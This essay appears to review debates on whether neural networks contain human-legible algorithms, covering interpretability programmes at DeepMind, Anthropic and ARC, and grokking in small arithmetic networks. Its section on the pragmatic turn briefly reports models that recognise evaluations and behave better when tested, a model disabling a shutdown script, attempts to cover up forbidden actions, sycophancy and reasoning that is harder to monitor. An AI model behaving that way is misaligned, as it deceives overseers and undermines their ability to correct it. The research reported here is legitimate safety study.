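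Their alternative is representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Such a pattern can help control a model without revealing how the model decides what is true. Lillicrap and Kording would also doubt the comparison with the weather. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell, by contrast, may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience, and the weights of a trained network similarly store what the network has learned. The sceptics therefore disagree about whether a compact, accurate higher-level description exists.

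### Whether performance and interpretability conflict

Several of these arguments imply that the best models will be the hardest to explain. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists aren't discouraged, and he thinks AI researchers shouldn't be either. His reply is close to Olah's argument from access. It doesn't answer the argument from compressibility, because Lillicrap and Kording also assume complete access.

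Potts's practical examples are a better reply. Researchers discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. This discovery helped others improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. Studying how transformers represent word order also contributed to methods that let them handle very long texts. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that attempts to understand trained networks were still far from useful for improving them. Potts's examples show that understanding part of a network can improve performance, but they don't show that anyone can explain a whole high-performing model.

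He concedes that current methods may not deliver the necessary insights, and that interpretability has contributed little to safety so far. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI responded by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner also deny that there is a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding when neuroscientists use deep networks as models, though they agree that the networks are hard to understand.

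### The claim that people already know the mechanism

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the premise that neural networks are mysterious, because people designed and built them and know their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. They argue that unpredictable behaviour does not undermine this knowledge, since experts cannot always predict the behaviour of even pendulums and databases. In their view, talk of black boxes mystifies the technology and helps companies sell it.

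They use "mechanism" for the structure that engineers specify. In mechanistic interpretability, the word usually refers to what the trained weights do. *Evaluating Explanations*, for example, requires a step-by-step causal chain inside the model that makes testable predictions. Usage varies even within the field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies a narrow technical sense that requires a causal claim, a broader one that covers any study of a model's internals, and two cultural senses that refer to research communities.

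Hasson and colleagues partly agree with Guest and colleagues, but call artificial networks "glass boxes" and think that architecture, learning rule and objective provide the right kind of understanding. Lillicrap and Kording also value these three things, but argue that these don't explain how a trained network classifies an image. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) finds nothing mysterious in a single neuron, but notes that predicting which abilities will appear as a network grows is practically impossible.

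Guest and colleagues are right that we can understand a system without being able to predict it. But a pendulum's equations fit on one line, while the equation for a trained network includes every weight it has learned. Their sense of mechanism also misses important differences. When a network learning modular addition stops relying on memorised answers, it becomes able to solve problems it has never seen. Its weights have changed, but its architecture, objective and training data are the same as before.

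## The view that legibility is partial and depends on the level of description

Other researchers expect clear explanations for some networks, or some aspects of a network, but not for others. Olah has suggested that legibility rises and falls as models become more capable. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now focus on the aspects of a model they can explain, without waiting for a complete explanation. The Alignment Research Center still hopes for complete explanations, but doesn't require them to be human-readable.

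### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's position after long discussions with him, but warned that the post was his own interpretation. Olah thought that researchers willing to inspect every neuron could turn a network back into code that people understand. The code would be faithful to the network, but it might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has more than 20 million lines. The network would be legible in its parts, but its code would be far too long for anyone to follow from start to finish.

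Olah expected interpretability to vary with model strength, and he drew a curve of the relationship. It starts high because the simplest models are easy to read. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, a coefficient of 2,000 on floor area means that each extra square metre adds 2,000 to the predicted price. The curve then dips. Olah's theory was that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Stronger models can express the full concepts, which makes them easier to read, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, he guessed, their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

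Each stretch of the curve implies something that researchers can look for:

| Models | Legibility | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | High | A person can read the method off the parameters. |
| Middling | Low | Units respond to rough versions of real concepts, and become clearer when the model has more capacity. |
| Strong, up to about human level | Rising | Of two models trained for the same task, the better one has more units that a person can describe accurately. |
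| Beyond human level | Falling | Units still respond consistently, but to things for which people have no concept. |

Hubinger's example of the rise is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. InceptionV1 is also more accurate but has only about a twelfth as many parameters, so the comparison supports a link between legibility and performance but is weak evidence about capacity. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata has since reported that 99–100% of them are after improvements to the architecture that left the network's size and training data unchanged. If his judgement of those neurons is right, at least part of the dip came from fixable faults in the network's design rather than its capacity.

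The curve also describes concepts, and a model's concepts could become crisper while also becoming more numerous. Single units would then be easier to label in a stronger model, but a full account of its behaviour would be longer.

Hubinger thinks the final fall in legibility results from assuming that the reader is an unaided human. With help from AI systems, an overseer might find that legibility keeps rising or levels off. If so, the last stretch of the curve depends partly on the reader, and two researchers could disagree about whether a network is legible because they assume help from different AI systems.

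### The pragmatic turn

Olah's curve is a forecast, whereas DeepMind's change of direction came after years of work on real models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team gave up on complete reverse engineering. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated one, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. This makes the results of causal experiments harder to interpret. Another obstacle is that models now do much of their work over long stretches of generated text and calls to outside tools, which makes the overall algorithm much more complicated.

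Sparse autoencoders have also fallen short, because their reconstructions never quite match the original activations and the error shows no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests that the error contains information about the model and is not just noise.

The team concluded that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matters for performance. They think the field's successes come from the legible structure and that researchers have made little progress on the tail. They add that their change of strategy doesn't depend on this view, and that they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed given time and investment.

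The team still aims to explain behaviour, but now tests explanations on what it calls proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, used this approach to study what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found the largest differences at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack fairly well when given the word "Wait" to continue from.

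Venhoff and Arcuschin therefore suspected that the base model already had the ability but was poor at judging when to use it. They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. One sentence can describe much of what the training changed, but it doesn't explain how either model carries out a single reasoning step.

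Partial understanding can also be enough to change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have produced the bad behaviour directly, though they doubt it. Even without that complication, the result shows only that the researchers could change the model's behaviour, which takes much less understanding than knowing its algorithm.

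The team expected a classifier built from a few sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. They may have learned more about autoencoders from this result than they would have from two years of better reconstruction scores. They still use autoencoders to discover things they wouldn't have thought to look for. Nanda himself now aims for much less than a complete understanding of a model. The summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with him suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, provided other safety techniques fill the gaps.

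Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety within 18 months, and to studying "model cognition at different levels of abstraction". He stresses the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

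The two teams differ on how much can be learned without looking inside a model. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the prompt specified that shutdown took priority. Lindsey worries that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

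According to a July 2026 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. A higher-level description could cover only the small set. It might be short enough to follow and still useful for monitoring, but it would leave out most of the computation.

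Neither team's decision is strong evidence that large networks lack legible algorithms. Both teams want results soon, and a research programme can be too slow for that even if its assumptions about networks are correct. DeepMind's technical reasons, especially the persistent error in sparse autoencoders, are more relevant to the question.

### Explanations that no person needs to read

The Alignment Research Center seeks complete explanations of neural networks without requiring that humans be able to understand them. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) describes the center's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of verbal ones. The hope is that computers could find these explanations and use them to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous,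 even if the behaviour is too rare to show up in tests.

A strict proof about a large network would probably be impractical, so the Center studies heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that new information can overturn. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the basic rule in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. It treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in a thousand. The default estimate of the danger is:

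1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Suppose a network fails only when two signals come on together, and each comes on for one input in a thousand. If the signals are independent, someone testing random inputs would need about a million of them to see one failure. If an analysis of the weights shows that both signals copy the same earlier neuron, they always come on together, and the estimated failure rate rises to one in a thousand. This argument uses the network's internal structure but doesn't require knowing what either signal means.

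Hilton proposes scoring explanations by how many bits of surprise they remove. Suppose a circuit that outputs 0 whenever its two halves agree outputs 0 on all 1,000 test inputs. If each output had been a coin toss, this would amount to 1,000 bits of surprise. An analyst then notices that 50 adjustable bits in one half match the corresponding 50 in the other, which guarantees that the halves agree. The match is itself a coincidence with 50 bits of surprise, but it makes the outputs unsurprising, so the total falls from 1,000 bits to 50.

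It isn't obvious that every striking regularity has an explanation of this kind. Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) offers a conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a different string. With strings of 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would turn about a thousand of those into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If a circuit does this for none of them, luck is not a believable explanation. Neyman conjectured that every such circuit has a reasonably short hint, which could be meaningless to a person, that a fast checking program would accept, and that for at least 99% of random circuits the program would accept no hint.

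The Center's work distinguishes two properties that arguments about neural networks often conflate. A network has structure if there is a reason for its behaviour that is more compact than a list of its outputs. It is human-legible if a person can follow that reason. Successful generalisation is evidence of structure, but it doesn't show that anyone can read what the network has learned, as the zip file example illustrated. The Center could accept an explanation that is as long as the network itself, so it would not be a problem for the Center if Lillicrap and Kording were right that people will never understand an ImageNet network compactly.

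If the Center succeeded, its explanations might be faithful, complete and predictive but still not short. It may not succeed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods on small transformers and found that searching for inputs that cause a rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, although both beat random sampling. The Center has since published a set of tiny uninterpreted networks as test cases.

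### Whether the middle position predicts anything

A view that predicts partial success everywhere is hard to refute, because its proponents can count any clean circuit as part of the legible structure and attribute any failure to find one to the tail of messy heuristics.

Critics of the pragmatic turn also object to its methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by its effect on a metric favours work that moves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. *Balancing rigor and utility* is more sympathetic, but objects that the DeepMind team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognise the danger. A lie detector that caught only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They sensibly advise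 researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could fail, but this relies on researchers thinking of the right ones.

Their reply to the broader worry is that a proxy task can be a prediction that might turn out to be false. For example, the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests implies that removing the direction should stop the refusals, and it does. This reply defends particular explanations well, but to defend the general view that legibility is partial, its proponents have to predict in advance where legibility will fail.

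Olah's curve is the easiest to test, since it would be wrong if better models consistently had less describable units well before they reached human level. Researchers could also test DeepMind's picture by plotting how much of a network's behaviour an explanation predicts against the explanation's length. If legible algorithms are the norm, the line should climb quickly to nearly 100%. If there is usually no short algorithm, it should climb slowly throughout. If there is a legible core with a messy tail, it should climb quickly at first and then slowly for a long stretch. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small fits this last pattern, and the model's mistakes fall in the slow part.

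## What networks trained on small tasks have shown

The clearest examples of legible algorithms come from small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers know the right answer to every question, and they can often run the network on every possible input. The most studied task is modular addition, where a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

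### A network that learned late

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on tasks of this kind often soon get every training example right but fail on new ones, as if they had only memorised. Much later, their accuracy on new examples rises sharply. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It read two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got those right, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all of the other 8,900 or so right.

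### Addition by rotation

The network converts each number into an angle, adds the two angles and looks for the answer that matches the total. It does this at several frequencies. The frequency k is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, p − 1 winds around a circle. For each frequency, the steps are:

1. Look up cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for the first number, a, and the same two values for the second number, b. Each pair of values is a point on the circle.
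2. Combine the values with two trigonometric identities, where x = 2πka/p and y = 2πkb/p:
   - cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
   - sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). A similar identity gives this score if the network multiplies the results of step 2 by fixed numbers, which its output weights can store.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the right answer gets the highest score. Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2:

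| Possible answer c | a + b − c | Angle, less full turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

With p = 113, a single frequency would score the right answer only about 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network therefore added the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, that answer would total about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

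### The evidence for the algorithm

Nobody designed the network to do trigonometry, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that it does. They started with the embedding, the table of numbers that encodes each input. It contained substantial waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network relied on five of those. They then checked step 2, where certain weighted sums of the neurons' activations should equal the cosine and sine of the combined angle if the account is right. The cosine and sine explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in those sums.

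Most individual neurons fitted too. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The account leaves out some of what the network does, including the behaviour of 79 neurons, but removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the network does this task better without the omitted part.

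Because the team knew the algorithm, they could also check saved copies of the network to see when it had appeared. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its performance on new pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came only after this, as the network lost its memorised answers. The team attributes this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok.

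According to Barez and colleagues, other researchers used this idea of two competing circuits to predict behaviour that nobody had yet seen. One prediction, which experiments confirmed, was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data. A successful prediction is better evidence for the idea than a good fit to a finished network.

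The algorithm may be present even earlier than Nanda and colleagues thought. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks without attention, whose input weights form nearly square waves. Some of these networks had failed to generalise because their training labels were noisy. The paper took the timing of each wave from them and used it to build idealised networks. The original networks were right 0.40% of the time, and the idealised ones 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. However, the researchers supplied the shape of the waves and took only their timing from the original networks. Those networks contained most of the ingredients of the algorithm but did not run it successfully.

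Similar waves appear in other network designs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a small set of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) used a network so simple that he could write down weights that solve the task without training, but his trained networks contained some noise that those weights lack.

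### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition from the one Nanda and colleagues described. It called the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The lines divide the circle into slices, like a pizza. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on one input by values that depend on the other, which attention heads can do, whereas the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

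The two algorithms usually choose the same answer but give it different scores. The Pizza's score for an answer c is approximately:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the example with p = 5, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 have the answer 2. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2. If the inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so the Pizza can't use it to identify the answer.

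Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. They isolated single circles in the second network and tried to predict its outputs with each formula. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, 75% might have looked like fair support for the Clock. Circuits in larger models typically explain a similar share of the behaviour.

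The network with fixed attention got 33% of answers right with one circle and 91% with three. Several circles compensate for the Pizza's blind spot, because inputs opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The team then trained networks with attention strengths between those of the two designs. At a fixed width, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

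Many networks did neither. Among networks that reached 100% accuracy, 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings by the team's measure, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left the study of their algorithms for future work. We can't infer from these percentages how often ordinary training produces a circle, because the team deliberately varied the design and used a strict threshold for circularity. But the results do show that a network can reach perfect accuracy on a simple task without learning the textbook solution.

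### One description that covers both

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

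Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues think networks work with approximate cosets. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of answers that sit close together when the numbers are arranged around the circle at that frequency. Neurons at other frequencies are active for different groups, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

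Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of p, so a much larger p requires only a few more. They counted frequencies in networks trained with many values of p, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. For p = 113, their formula implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other answer by 0.4, on a scale where the right answer scores 4. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

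The team trained networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, and replaced their neurons with fitted waves. This usually preserved accuracy. In the first layer, nearly every neuron followed a single wave. Neurons in later transformer layers required a more complicated formula. When p was 66, which divides into equal groups and so has exact cosets, the networks tended to use the frequencies that rely on those cosets.

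This description is simpler and more general because it omits how the weights combine the inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Someone who knew only the abstract algorithm could not predict that a Pizza network would be less confident about 0 + 2 than about 3 + 4. Whether these networks run one algorithm or two therefore depends on what the reader wants to predict. Whether the available evidence can ever single out one mechanism is a question that also applies beyond modular addition.

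Simple one-layer networks use every possible frequency, but they use only a handful if they also learn their own encoding of the inputs. McCracken and colleagues discovered what triggers this change but don't know why it happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

### Three explanations of the same network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a well-behaved way of combining any two of them. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Three teams studied how a network with one hidden layer learns to predict the combined rearrangement, and each gave a different explanation.

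*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the trigonometric algorithm from modular addition to other groups. Matrices can represent the elements of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. In modular addition, these matrices are rotations. The paper proposes that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

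Their evidence resembled Nanda and colleagues' evidence for modular addition. The theory predicts particular patterns in the network's 120 output scores, and two of these patterns explained 85% of the variation. Using only those two reduced the loss by 70%. The network's input and output tables also contained almost nothing besides the entries of the relevant matrices. Ablating the parts that should matter under the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

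In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the network uses cosets, which here are sets of rearrangements that have something in common, such as moving an object from position 1 to position 5.

Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position j, and the second moves the object in position i to position 5. Together they move the object in position 1 to position 5 only if i equals j. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron receives a different number for each j (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4) and the opposite number for the matching i, so the two inputs cancel exactly when i equals j. The 25 combinations of starting and final positions are together more than enough to identify any of the 120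 rearrangements.

A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so it gives the same output for a sum of −4 as for a sum of 0. On this account, the network needs extra neurons to make up for this. An absolute value would separate the two sums directly. Stander and colleagues replaced every ReLU with an absolute value and, as their theory had predicted, the networks remained perfectly accurate while their loss fell enormously. The theory also correctly predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would reduce accuracy to 0%, and that reversing the signs of both would leave it at 100%.

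They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. If a network counts how many cosets two rearrangements share, its scores will correlate with the patterns the matrix theory predicts, even if it never multiplies a matrix.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They proposed that the network stores a small set of points that the rearrangements shuffle. The simplest set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

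This explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The second kind needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a computer program that calculates a minimum accuracy for a given network, which the network is guaranteed to reach. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network, and works out how much the real network's scores could differ. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences between the networks can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

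Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee with less work. The team trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared the results:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
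| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the new explanation combines very different results. The explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't match the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The networks had the same task and design and differed only in their random start, yet the team could explain some and not others.

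A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices. The team accepts that some of its assumptions about the coset account may have been too pessimistic. Anything important that an explanation leaves out makes the guarantee worse, so a good guarantee strongly supports the explanation.

Interventions like Stander and colleagues' have the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues tried the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. An experiment can rule out an explanation that predicts the wrong result, but a correct prediction is weak evidence if rival explanations predict the same thing. Chughtai and colleagues' account was weakest on how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, a step they had not examined in detail. Their tests mainly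 showed that the right quantities were present before and after it.

The dispute lasted from February 2023 to October 2024, even though researchers could inspect every weight and test every input. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is extremely hard to be confident about an explanation even in such a simple setting. An explanation of a language model supported by a good fit and a few successful ablations has passed roughly the same tests as Chughtai and colleagues' account.

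### Tiny networks that resist full explanation

Modular addition might be an unusually easy case. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of test networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters, and most of them have proved harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes several that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

ARC's demanding definition of understanding requires estimating the network's accuracy by reasoning about its weights, not by trying examples. The estimate should be at least as good as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, ARC also applies its surprise accounting, which requires that the explanation leave no more unexplained coincidence than training put into the weights.

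The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC considers it fully understood. The network's output follows a different linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. In two of these regions, the formula should multiply both numbers by the same amount, but the multipliers differ by about 1 part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this mismatch that the network should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which is very close to the measured rate.

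A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases it had to check, and thinks it more or less understands this network.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of it are easy to interpret. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Another stores how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with the maximum of certain earlier ones. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC can't explain them well enough to estimate the network's accuracy from the explanation. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted.

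A person could solve this task with a very short program that remembers the two largest numbers so far and their positions. Task complexity, the explanation that Lillicrap and Kording's argument about object recognition would suggest, therefore isn't why the network is hard to understand. The reason may be that it has too few neurons. ARC extended the readable part of the network into its own design, which is right 99% of the time but needs 22 hidden neurons. The trained network had only 16, so it could not have used that design. Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, had 512 neurons for five frequencies.

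ARC's standard is also much stricter than those used in the work on modular addition. An account could be short, correct and useful to a person without letting anyone calculate how often the network fails. The 432-parameter network is clear evidence that complete explanations are hard to find, but weaker evidence that the network has no legible algorithm, because five of its neurons already have simple descriptions.

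### What carries over to large models

Whether these findings apply to large models depends partly on whether Olah and colleagues were right that different networks learn similar circuits, a claim known as universality. Chughtai and colleagues argued that lessons from small networks will transfer if universality holds, and that otherwise researchers should concentrate on automated methods for studying large models directly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, still treats such transfer as conditional on universality.

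Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for a weak form of universality. Their networks seemed to learn solutions from one family, but which solutions they learned varied with the random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how those weights determine which frequencies a network adopts in modular addition. Later work changed the description of the family in the group task, but the variation between networks remained. Knowing the family helps researchers a great deal because they know to look for waves or cosets, but nobody has a comparable list of the methods a network might use to write a legal argument.

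Mathematicians had also studied these tasks thoroughly before any network learned them. Stander and colleagues list this among the advantages they had, along with a small network and access to every possible input. A researcher who knows Fourier analysis can recognise a wave in the weights. If a language model used an equally neat method that nobody had discovered before, researchers might not recognise it.

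The data are narrow too. Researchers can test all 12,769 sums and so cannot miss a rare case, but they cannot test a language model on every possible prompt. Each of these networks also had only one objective, so almost everything in it served the same calculation, whereas the parts of a language model that do one task may also do many others. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that larger models contain more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

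The most important difference may be the kind of knowledge the task requires. Modular addition has a method that needs smaller weights than memorising the answers, so weight decay could push the network towards it. No such method exists for the fact that clowns often carry balloons. We should expect the pressure that produced the trigonometric algorithm to produce compact methods only where the data have a compact rule. Arithmetic inside a language model is an obvious place to look for such methods.

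The warnings from small networks seem to apply to large networks more reliably than the successes do. If an explanation of a one-layer network can be convincing but wrong, there is no reason to think that an explanation of a network with billions of weights is less likely to be. And if changing the strength of attention can change the algorithm a network learns, an explanation of one model may not hold for another.

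AlgZoo is harder to generalise from. ARC argues that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully must first be able to understand the tiny networks. This is plausible if the goal is a complete explanation, but a large model may find the second-largest number in a different and more readable way because it has far more neurons.

Work on modular addition gives mixed support to the idea that extra capacity makes networks easier to understand. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrow networks often combined a main frequency with a weaker second one, and that this was less common in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues found that deeper networks were less likely to arrange their inputs in circles. Large language models are wider and deeper than these networks. Training wider networks on ARC's task would show whether the 432-parameter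 network is hard to understand because it is too narrow.

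## Whether the methods would reveal an algorithm that is there

ARC could not explain most of a network with 432 parameters. How strongly a failure like this suggests that a network contains no legible algorithm depends on how often the methods find one that is there. Researchers can check this by testing the methods on systems they already understand, such as a computer chip or a network built to run a known program. They can also test whether the methods produce explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

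### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had worked out the chip's wiring from microscope photographs, accurately enough to simulate all 3,510 transistors running a game. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the data cover only the first ten seconds of each.

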